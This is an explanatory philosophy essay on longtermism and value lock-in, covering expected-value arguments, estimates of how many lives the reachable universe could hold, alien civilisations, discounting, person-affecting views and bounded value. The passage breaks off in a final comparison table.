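# Value lock-in and the moral stakes of the light cone

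## The argument and the terms it uses

Value lock-in is an event that makes the values of those in power persist for an extremely long time. Some moral philosophers think that such an event, like human extinction, carries far higher stakes than almost anything else people alive today can influence. They argue that civilisation from Earth might spread through billions of galaxies and last for trillions of years, with vastly more lives than have been lived so far. Those lives will exist only if humanity survives, and how good they are may depend on which values become permanent. If people today can even slightly improve the odds of survival or of good values becoming permanent, the good they can expect to do is enormous.

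In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley base their case on the observation that an astronomical number of people could exist in the future, and on the claim that when something happens does not affect its moral importance. The full argument has five premises.

1. The accessible universe, meaning the galaxies that craft from Earth could still reach, could hold vastly more value than the present world does.
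2. That value counts fully, whenever it occurs.
3. Some events could settle, for a very long time, whether and how that value comes about.
4. People alive now can change the probabilities of those events.
5. The right way to rank options is by their expected value.

Therefore, effects on those events outweigh nearly everything else in the ranking.

The premises combine factual and ethical claims, sometimes in a single premise. The premise about size depends both on how many people could live in other galaxies, which is a question for astronomers and engineers, and on the ethical question of whether a universe with more people is better. Someone could also accept every claim about the future and still refuse to rank options by expected value.

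Even with all five in place, the conclusion follows only if the quantities are right. Let V be the value at stake in some event, Δp the change in its probability that an effort would bring about, and B the benefit of the best ordinary use of the same effort. Working on the event does more good in expectation when Δp × V is greater than B. The change in probability needed is therefore anything above B/V, which shrinks towards zero as V grows. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, includes as a separate step the requirement that humanity be able to shape the long-run path of civilisation in "not-ridiculously-small ways". Making the future one millionth better, in expectation, would be enough. The direction of the change also matters, since a large V is no help to a person who can alter the odds but cannot tell whether the change is for better or worse.

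### Expected value

Expected value is the average of the possible values of an action's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a coastguard has one boat and two distress calls. Sending the boat north will certainly save 10 people. Sending it south has a one in five chance of saving 100 people, and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 10 for the northern trip and (0.2 × 100) + (0.8 × 0) = 20 for the southern one. A coastguard who ranks by expected value goes south, even though that trip will probably save nobody. The ranking depends on the evidence available when the coastguard decides, so the choice was not necessarily a mistake if the boat comes back empty.

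The argument about the far future uses the same arithmetic, with much smaller probabilities and much larger payoffs. For example, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, average earlier estimates to put the chance that a pandemic will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000. They then assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by a hundredth. Each $100 therefore lowers the chance of extinction by roughly 2 in 10 million billion, a tiny reduction that becomes significant when multiplied by the number of future lives that extinction would prevent.

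| Expected number of future lives | Extra lives per $100 spent on pandemics |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 200 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 200 |
| 10¹⁴ (biological life on Earth only) | 0.02 |

For comparison, $100 spent on mosquito nets in malarial regions saves about 0.025 lives in the near future. The health programme does far better than the nets on the main estimate and slightly worse on the most restricted one. The estimates for the programme differ only in the assumed size of the future.

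### The light cone and the accessible universe

Physics limits that size. The future light cone of an event is the region of space and time that something could reach from the event by travelling no faster than light, so it contains everything the event could ever affect. Here "the light cone" means the future light cone of Earth at the present moment.

Because the expansion of space is speeding up, light leaving Earth today will never reach the more distant galaxies, however long it travels. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that such a signal could reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, a boundary cosmologists call the event horizon. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, less than 5% of those astronomers can currently observe. According to the encyclopedia article *The Expanding Universe* (2025), most galaxies visible in deep-space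 photographs such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond the event horizon, so nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today.

The accessible universe is smaller than the region light could reach, because spacecraft travel slower than light. The distance they can cover is proportional to their speed, and the volume of space they can reach is proportional to the cube of that distance. At a steady tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth as much matter as light could, or about 20 million galaxies. All these figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord warns that some evidence casts doubt on this model.

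### What makes an outcome better

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. It doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, because a person can think an outcome would be better and still think it wrong to kill or lie to bring it about. The axiology that fits the argument most directly is the total view, on which an outcome's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. For example, 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 5 each have a total of 50 billion, while 20 billion people with a wellbeing of 4 each have a total of 80 billion. The larger population is therefore the better outcome on this view, even though each person in it is worse off.

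Other theories of value can also support the argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives two sufficient conditions: one person's welfare must not count for less because many other happy people exist, and value must not count for less because it is distant in time. A theory on which friendship, character or beauty has value can meet both.

The argument depends heavily on the condition about time. Greaves and MacAskill accept that it would fail if wellbeing lost even a modest share of its value with each year of delay. Beckstead defends the condition with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years from now. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury is more than a hundred times worse than an identical later one, which is very hard to believe.

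An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a much greater difference between the two wars. Survivors of the first could rebuild, and civilisation might go on for another billion years.

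Humanity can also lose its potential without dying out. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes. Philosophers disagree about how to define an existential catastrophe. One question in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) is whether to define it as a loss of potential or of expected value. The choice matters for lock-in because a people who could overthrow their dictator, but almost certainly never will, keep their potential but lose most of the expected value of their future.

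Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions made today. Greaves and MacAskill apply this to decisions such as how a society or a donor should spend money on doing good, or which career a graduate should choose. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They take the far future to start about a century from now.

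The five premises support only that claim, which is about how good the options are. Greaves and MacAskill defend a separate, deontic version about what people ought to do. They also think that strong longtermism would hold even if humanity never left Earth, so doubting that anyone will settle other galaxies is not enough to reject it. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, by Greaves and Tarsney, considers how much longtermism would demand in practice. It finds that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form, and leaves open whether that form or a more expansive one is more plausible.

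### How much of the stakes comes from lock-in

Someone can accept that the stakes are enormous and deny that lock-in accounts for most of them. Perhaps nearly everything turns on survival, and any civilisation that survives will end up about equally good. *Beyond Existential Risk* provides a way to keep the two claims apart. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, counting a future after catastrophe as zero. With b for doing nothing and x for some action, the action's gain in expected value is

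(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The part before the plus sign is the gain from making existential catastrophe less likely. The rest is the gain from a trajectory change, which means a lasting change in how good the future is if we avoid catastrophe.

If there is a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the future that follows is worth 100 units, raising the chance to 91% adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. Leaving the chance alone and making the surviving future 2% better adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units. The second gain is larger whether a unit stands for a trillion lives or a trillion trillion, because the size of the future multiplies both gains equally. Size therefore cannot be used to decide which kind of project deserves priority. Beckstead similarly argues against treating existential risk as the only target, because a small improvement in lasting values or norms, though it would do less good than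 preventing a catastrophe, may be much easier to achieve.

Lock-in is, roughly, an event that rules out most of the long-run outcomes that were likely before it. It can be an existential catastrophe, such as a permanent tyranny that destroys nearly all the value of the future, or a trajectory change, such as a set of entrenched laws that makes the future 5% worse. Comparing lock-in with extinction is therefore different from comparing trajectory changes with existential catastrophes.

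### From astronomical waste to lock-in

Bostrom gave the argument its modern form in 2003, when he calculated the lives forgone for every second that humanity delays settling nearby galaxies. He concluded that we should favour safety over speed, since cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Beckstead's 2013 dissertation widened the aim from preventing catastrophe to improving the whole course of civilisation. In an earlier version of *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2019) claimed that the best option in a wide class of decisions is the one with the best effects on the very long run. Their 2021 version limited the thesis to the most important decisions and stated it more precisely. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* followed in 2022. In 2025 Forethought published a group of papers by MacAskill, some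 with Fin Moorhouse, on how to make the future better and whether present choices can have permanent effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* continued that work in January 2026, arguing that people who care about the long term should try to improve any lock-in that occurs as well as prevent catastrophe.

Critics complain that this kind of reasoning can justify almost anything. They say it can favor an action because of a tiny probability of enormous benefit (fanaticism), support opposite actions equally well when nobody can tell which would turn out better (cluelessness), and excuse harmful means when the end is grand enough. Greaves and MacAskill themselves count fanaticism and cluelessness among the weakest points in their case, along with their figures for what a given sum of money can achieve.

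## How much life the reachable universe could hold

Most people who defend the premise about size begin by counting lives. Bostrom's 2003 calculation covers only the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and it needs just three numbers. The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁷. If a computer could produce a conscious mind by simulating a brain, the supercluster could run

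10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. Assuming that each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs about 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

Bostrom also gives an estimate that excludes digital minds. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second of delay loses the potential for over 10¹³ lives, around a hundred times as many people as have ever been born. In both estimates, he assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.

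### Safety before speed

Bostrom puts safety ahead of speed, even though delay causes losses on this scale, because a delay loses only part of the time during which civilisation could use the stars, while extinction loses all of it. He treats a one-percentage-point reduction in risk as worth a delay of 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion years is 10 million. People today could realistically delay settlement by only years or decades, so even a tiny gain in safety outweighs the delay.

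Ord gets a similar result by counting the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach. About three are lost every year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting 10 million years would lose about 0.2% of them, and waiting a billion years about 20%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what civilisation does in each galaxy, by more than one part in 5 billion.

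Safety outweighs speed by this much only if the lives of people who might never exist count in full. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction would cut about 40 years from the life of each of the 6 billion people then alive, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But technology might let some people now alive live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, and every delay means that more of them die of old age first, so speed matters as well as safety.

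In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this narrower view to AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. According to its introductory note, Bostrom's paper sets aside the impersonal view, on which the aim is to minimise existential risk, so it doesn't overturn the argument from 2003.

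### From one planet to billions of galaxies

Later estimates count the whole future instead of the loss per second. Greaves and MacAskill use six scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021).

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
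| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

In the Earth scenario, Newberry uses the United Nations projection of 11 billion people in 2100 and assumes that humanity lasts a million years, which is within the usual range for a mammal species. The Solar System scenario multiplies that population by 2 billion, because the Sun gives out about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. This scenario lasts 2.5 billion years, about half of the Sun's remaining main lifetime. In the Milky Way scenario, people spread to other stars and survive for trillions of years, while new stars are still forming. The digital scenarios devote 1% of the available sunlight to minds that need about as much power as a human brain.

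Newberry's figure of 10²⁵ lives per century for biological people in the Milky Way seems to be wrong. He describes it as the Solar System figure multiplied by the number of stars, but 10¹⁹ × 10¹¹ is 10³⁰. He warns that his paper is a working draft that probably contains errors. Correcting this one would increase the estimate of future lives, but the calculations here use the published number.

Newberry also estimates that settlement beyond the Milky Way, reaching an average of about 4 billion galaxies, could support roughly 10⁴⁵ biological lives or 10⁵⁴ digital ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates at least 10⁵⁸ digital lives, assuming that nobody else is using the stars (the passage is reposted online as *How big is the cosmic endowment*). The two digital estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, though they cover much the same region.

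### Why the largest scenario dominates

If someone gives biological humanity only a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way, that possibility alone adds 0.0001 × 10³⁶ = 10³² to the expected number of future lives. If humanity were certain to stay on Earth without digital minds, the expected number would be 10¹⁴. How the person divides the other 99.99% among the smaller scenarios therefore hardly changes the expected total.

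Pessimism affects the expected number of future lives much less than optimism does. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves it. But if someone who expects 10 billion lives per century for a million years comes to think there is a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises about a hundredfold.

Greaves and MacAskill don't assign a probability to every scenario. A one-in-a-trillion chance of the biological Milky Way scenario would by itself contribute 10²⁴, the main estimate in their pandemic example. Their low estimate, 10¹⁸, matches a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, with no digital minds and no wider settlement. Their restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, is the figure in the first row of the table.

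"The Case for Strong Longtermism" says that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. This is slightly too strong. Newberry describes a sceptical reader who rules out settling the Milky Way, gives the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, and expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. The biological Solar System scenario contains 10²⁷ lives, so this reader's expected number is about 0.0001 × 10²⁷ = 10²³. Newberry reports 10²⁸, which is more than that scenario would contain even if it were certain. A fairly ordinary sceptic can therefore fall below the paper's main estimate, though still 100,000 times above its low one. This calculation doesn't settle whether such small probabilities should guide decisions, or whether value keeps growing with the number of lives.

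### Physical limits and the cost of settlement

Ord estimates that the region light from Earth could still reach contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Counting only starlight may understate the energy available, because stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, while matter falling towards a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. But about 98% of matter is either dark matter or thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

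Travellers moving at a constant fraction of light speed would reach half of the galaxies accessible to them within 30 billion years and 99% within 100 billion, when many stars will still be burning. After about 150 billion years, expansion will have cut off each group of galaxies from the others. Anyone still in our own group would then be limited to its galaxies, which number about 55 today. They would have plenty of time to use them and could gain by waiting, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures. After 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times more computation than it would today. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since there may be no hardware that works reliably in such cold.

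All these limits would change if the standard account of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, were badly wrong. If the acceleration ended, there would be no finite limit on the number of galaxies travellers could reach, although most matter might decay before they arrived. If dark energy grew stronger, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms. Current measurements fit the standard account to within about 10%, but they don't exclude the alternatives.

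*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might make the journey. Machines dismantle Mercury and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. Each new collector supplies energy for mining more material, so the swarm grows exponentially and Mercury is gone in about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns then fire small probes directly at every galaxy within range. Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down and a machine that can copy itself. On arrival, the machine uses local rock and sunlight to build more probes, which spread through that galaxy. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach nearly every accessible star.

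Armstrong and Sandberg assume the machine weighs 30 grams, but also repeat the calculation for a 500-ton machine based on a detailed design from 1980. The last two columns show how long the collectors would take to gather the energy for all the launches.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Galaxies within reach | 30-gram machine | 500-ton machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
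| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

For the slowest probes, Ord's method would give an eighth of 20 billion galaxies, or 2.5 billion, which is over twenty times the figure in the table. Most of the gap arises because Ord assumes craft hold a steady speed, whereas the probes in the table coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

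### Reasons to expect a smaller future

Energy seems to be a lesser obstacle to settlement, since even 11,400 years of sunlight is a tiny part of what the Sun will give out. It is harder to make a machine that can lie dormant for millions or billions of years and then build an industry from rock. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task. An acorn shows that a one-gram object can assemble a large structure, but it doesn't have to survive a journey between galaxies first. They also admit that their figures for braking with nuclear fission may be too optimistic.

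Greaves and MacAskill reply that there are no known scientific obstacles to settling space. They ask whether we would be as surprised to learn that our descendants had spread across many solar systems as we would be to win the lottery. Most people probably wouldn't be, which is enough to support a credence in such settlement far above one in a trillion. The comparison is less persuasive for other galaxies. Newberry notes that the Voyager probes have already left the Solar System, while the case for intergalactic travel is purely theoretical and should carry less weight.

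We see no sign of alien civilisations, which is some evidence that settling the universe is not easy. Armstrong and Sandberg run their calculation backwards and find that a civilisation that set out 5 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from any of 77 million galaxies. Perhaps intelligent life almost never evolves, in which case we can infer little about our own prospects from not seeing any. But if civilisations usually destroy themselves before they can spread, humanity may well do the same.

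If digital minds can't be conscious, the digital rows of Newberry's table contain no lives that matter for their own sake, and the largest estimate across the six scenarios falls from 10⁴⁵ to 10³⁶. Settlement would also be harder, because Ord thinks people of flesh and blood would struggle to travel between galaxies. A 30-gram machine could carry a great deal of data but no passengers, so unless it created living people on arrival, it might fill a galaxy with industry that benefits nobody.

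Greaves and MacAskill say that the leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow for digital consciousness, which makes it hard to defend near-certainty that it is impossible. Even if digital beings were conscious, we would still need a way to count them. Newberry assumes that a human life remains a meaningful unit over billions of years. One commenter on *How big is the cosmic endowment* doubts this because future societies might resemble swarms, in which the individual is not the main bearer of value.

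Population could also shrink without any catastrophe. Richer societies tend to have fewer children, and Greaves and MacAskill mention a conjecture that the world's population will level off around 2100 and then decline indefinitely, even though the Earth could support many more people. If a population of 10 billion shrank by 1% a year, it would disappear within about 2,300 years. The total life lived in that time would be about a trillion person-years, or some 12 billion lifetimes of 80 years, which is thousands of times fewer than the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives.

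This objection defeats the estimates only for someone who is almost certain that the decline would never end. For someone who is 99% sure of it, the expected number of future lives is still about a hundredth as large as before. The decline would have to continue in every part of the world, because a single group that kept growing could eventually reverse it. Birth rates also would not limit the number of digital minds.

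The Doomsday Argument is a different challenge, based on our position in history. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If the total will eventually be 10³⁰, we are among the very first, which would be extremely improbable for someone placed at random among all the people who will ever live. According to the argument, a total that large is therefore very unlikely.

Newberry gives several replies to the Doomsday Argument. Some philosophers hold that we should reason as if chosen at random from all possible people, not just from all actual ones. A larger population then makes our existence more likely, which exactly cancels the effect of our early position. The argument also lowers the average forecast less than the typical one. It implies a 1/k chance that the total number of people ever born will exceed k times the number born so far. Each tenfold increase in the total is ten times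 less likely, so every further factor of ten adds the same amount to the average, which grows without limit. Finally, birth order is only one piece of evidence, alongside what we know about stars and technology.

### Other civilisations

The estimates so far assume that no other civilization will settle the galaxies before we do. Bostrom limited his estimate to a single supercluster partly because another civilization is more likely to have already settled part of a larger region.

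*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tries to estimate how much of the universe other civilisations will take. If evolution must pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a species like ours, the chance that it has done so by time T rises in proportion to Tⁿ. With six such steps, doubling the time available makes success 64 times as likely. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most advanced life ought to appear long after today, which makes our own arrival puzzlingly early. Hanson and colleagues propose that expansionist civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent newcomers from arising in the space they control, so any species that finds an empty sky must have appeared early.

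To complete their model, they assume that humanity appeared at a typical time for such civilisations to begin. They also infer that these civilisations expand very fast, since we would already see slower neighbours in our sky. The model implies that expansionist civilisations now occupy 40% to 50% of the universe, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

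A share of that size would give humanity between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 700 of the 20 billion galaxies that light from Earth could reach. The intergalactic scenarios would shrink in proportion, but the Milky Way scenarios would not change. Delay would also lose humanity more galaxies, since rivals could claim those it was slow to reach. Even so, a century is only half a millionth of 200 million years, so a modest gain in safety would still justify waiting a century. Neighbours would also limit how widely any locked-in set of values could spread.

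An empty-looking universe is weak evidence that nobody else is using it. Hanson and colleagues assume that expansion visibly changes the space it covers, though they allow that the changes could be subtle. In that case, expansion could be slower and astronomers might find the borders as large circular arcs in the sky. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues instead that machines could spread without producing anything we would notice. Ord describes how a civilisation might even hide deliberately, by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until the light could no longer escape the region it planned to settle.

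Other civilisations also affect how much would be lost if humanity died out. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. If no such species appeared, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, the region has a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance of staying empty after human extinction. If the replacements would be just as good as our descendants, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than a calculation that ignores them would suggest. MacAskill offers that reduction only as an example.

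The size of the reduction depends on how good the replacements would be. If another civilisation would take humanity's place with probability r, and its expected value would be q times that of a human-descended one, then preventing extinction has 1 − rq times the value it would have if nobody could replace us. With r at 75% and q at one half, this is 62.5%. With the same r, saving humanity would make the long-run future worse in expectation if q were above four thirds.

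In Hanson's model, r is close to 1, because neighbouring civilisations would eventually spread into the space that humanity left empty. If they did about as much good there as our descendants would have done, human extinction would make the far future only slightly worse. Anyone who accepts the model but still thinks extinction would be an astronomical loss must believe that our descendants would use the galaxies much better than others would.

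## Whether a larger future is a more valuable one

A future with 10³⁶ lives is better than one with 10¹⁴ only if each extra life adds value, regardless of when it is lived or how many other people exist. This condition fails under several theories of value. Some reduce the stakes to the scale of ordinary politics, while others leave the stakes enormous but change what is most worth preventing.

### Discounting the future

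Economists who advise governments usually count later benefits for less than earlier ones. One reason is that if people grow richer, an extra $100 will do less for them than it would for us. The standard formula is r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate on consumption, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. The term δ is pure time preference, the rate at which wellbeing itself loses value only because it comes later. Only δ matters to an argument that counts lives instead of dollars. In well-known work on climate change, Nicholas Stern set it at 0.1% a year and William Nordhaus at 1%.

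Even Stern's rate leaves almost nothing over long periods. Wellbeing 1,000 years away counts for 37% as much as wellbeing today, and wellbeing 100,000 years away is multiplied by

1 ÷ 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Newberry's largest estimate for the Milky Way was 10⁴⁵ lives. If the value of future lives is discounted by 0.1% a year, that many people living 100,000 years from now would together matter about as much as 40 people today.

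Discounting reduces the value of the future less if large populations arrive soon. Suppose people filled the Solar System within 1,000 years, at Newberry's rate of 10¹⁹ lives per century. Everyone who lived there afterwards would together count for about 4 × 10¹⁹ present lives with δ at 0.1%, and about 500,000 with δ at 3%. Bostrom was therefore right to say in 2003 that his conclusion could hold under some discounting. But distant galaxies and trillions of years would then add almost nothing, because the volume settlers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, while the discount compounds.

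Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys the arguments about δ, the rate at which future well-being is discounted simply because it is later. The usual argument for setting δ to zero is impartiality, since a headache hurts just as much in one year as in another. Another objection to a positive δ involves people who could live at different times. Suppose Sarah could be born in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and the timing would affect no one else. A positive δ can make the earlier birth the better outcome, even though it is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else.

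Applying the discount to the past as well would make a death in 1500 worse than a similar death today. If the discount applies only to the future, people will regret choices they made with good information. For example, someone who discounts future pleasures by 60% a day will choose one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday, knowing that they will regret it on Wednesday.

Some defenders of a positive δ reply that morality lets people favour those close to them, and that people are closer to their own generation than to later ones. But a parent can save their own child before two strangers without thinking that the strangers' deaths matter less. The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a more practical objection, calculating that with δ at zero, people might have to save more than two thirds of their income for descendants who would be richer anyway. Others reply that a higher η, which gives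 more weight to the needs of the poor, lowers that figure.

Another problem is that undiscounted sums may have no definite value if the future is infinite. *Government discounting controversies*, a working paper on public policy, concludes that the arguments for a discount rate near zero are weak. But the objections about partiality and sacrifice mainly concern how much the present generation must give up, so they could all be correct without making anyone's suffering in the year 3000 less bad.

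### People who may never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Failing to create happy people therefore doesn't make an outcome worse, because those people never exist to be worse off.

In a footnote to his 2003 paper, Bostrom explains why this removes nearly all of the far future from the calculation. Any policy with large effects changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different policies lead to different people. The policy doesn't make those people worse off, because without it they would never have lived. The same reasoning applies to lock-in as well as extinction, since permanent but mediocre values would harm no future person whose life was still worth living.

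The stakes could still be astronomical if some people now alive might reach the resources of space. In 2003, Bostrom thought it unwise to put the probability of this below about 1%. How much those people would gain depends on whether a person's wellbeing keeps rising with wealth. Bostrom admits that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means, but future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers.

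His 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom's most detailed treatment of existing people's interests, leaves space aside and considers only ageing and disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

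(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below 97%. The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 33% if the technology adds only 20 years, and to about 44% if people discount their own future years at 3%.

The paper also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year and there is no discounting, the best time to launch by its formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about nine years. On the total view, by contrast, one percentage point of safety was worth a delay of 10 million years.

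A reader's comment on Bostrom's paper objects that existing people want more than extra years of life. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Including those wishes makes extinction worse than the model implies, but it doesn't restore the original stakes, because the wishes of 8 billion people are tiny compared with 10³⁶ lives.

### Happy lives that cancel other things

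A strict person-affecting view has trouble explaining why it is wrong to create someone whose life will be nothing but agony. Many people instead accept the procreation asymmetry, on which adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. This seems to imply that extinction would be good, because some future people will be miserable and the happiness of the others does nothing to offset that.

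Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, shows that the implication fails by adapting an argument from the philosopher John Broome about two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. The numbers represent their lifetime wellbeing.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B because the same people exist in both and C has more wellbeing, equally shared. If adding Beom-seok's happy life is neutral, B is not worse than A, so C is not worse than A either. But C differs from A only in that Afryea is worse off and Beom-seok exists. Adding Beom-seok was supposed to make no difference, yet it must have cancelled Afryea's loss. Happy lives can cancel the badness of miserable ones in the same way, so a future containing both need not be worse than an empty one.

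Unfortunately for those who want humanity to continue, neutral lives can cancel good things too. If Afryea instead has 6 in B and both people have 5 in C, C is still better than B but not better than A. B therefore can't be better than A, even though Afryea gains and nobody loses. Someone might value humanity's survival for the sake of science or art, but the billions of neutral lives needed to sustain them could cancel their value.

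Neutrality may also disappoint people who adopt it to limit what we must give up now for the sake of the future. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality About Creating Good Lives*, agrees that it blocks one extreme claim, that enough extra future lives can outweigh any harm to people now. But Steele argues that future lives can still offset even extreme harm, so that the outcome is no worse overall. Under the asymmetry, a lock-in that permanently filled the galaxies with nothing but misery would also be as great a disaster as it is on the total view.

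### A ceiling on value

Most people think population size matters. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, says almost everyone would prefer our world of 8 billion people to a world with only one, slightly happier person. Many of the same people reject what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. This conclusion follows from the total view.

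*Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a theory on which value grows with total wellbeing but has a limit:

V = f(sum of wellbeing),

where f always rises but never passes a ceiling. Because f always rises, this theory ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does and doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion. It changes how much better one outcome is than another, and therefore which risks are worth taking.

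The paper supports the idea with an example called common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it. They are wonderfully happy and free to live as they like. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. On the total view, it would be right to give this up for a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, provided the better future had more than a thousand times as much wellbeing. A settled galaxy could have far more than that. Most people would refuse the gamble, however good the better future was.

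The refusal makes sense if value has a ceiling. Suppose a future's value is tanh(W/k), which starts at 0 and levels off at 1, where W is total wellbeing and k sets how soon the curve bends. If the utopia has a total wellbeing of 2k, its value is about 0.96, so all the galaxies in the accessible universe could add no more than 0.04. A 0.1% chance of the best possible future is worth at most 0.001. Survival still matters a great deal on this view, because extinction would forfeit nearly all possible value, but what is at stake is roughly the value of one flourishing planet.

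Some philosophers also use a ceiling on value to stop tiny chances of vast payoffs from dominating decisions, or to argue that nearly all surviving futures are about equally good. For this to work, the ceiling must be low enough for a utopia to come near it, but not so low that the world has nearly reached it already and the future adds little.

### Populations we cannot affect

A ceiling on total wellbeing also makes the value of our actions depend on people we will never meet. If civilisations in other galaxies have already brought the total close to the limit, humanity can add almost nothing. It seems absurd that the happiness of ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affects what is best to do today.

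*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that large populations elsewhere would make a bounded theory recommend much the same actions as the total view. Our contribution would be a small change to a huge total, and any smooth curve relating value to total wellbeing is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. Whether this argument succeeds depends on the shape of the curve. The table gives the ratio of the value added by a human future with total wellbeing 10k to the value added by one with total wellbeing k.

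| Curve | Nobody else exists | Others have wellbeing of 1,000k |
|---|---|---|
| W/(W + k) | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| tanh(W/k) | 1.3 | 1.2 |

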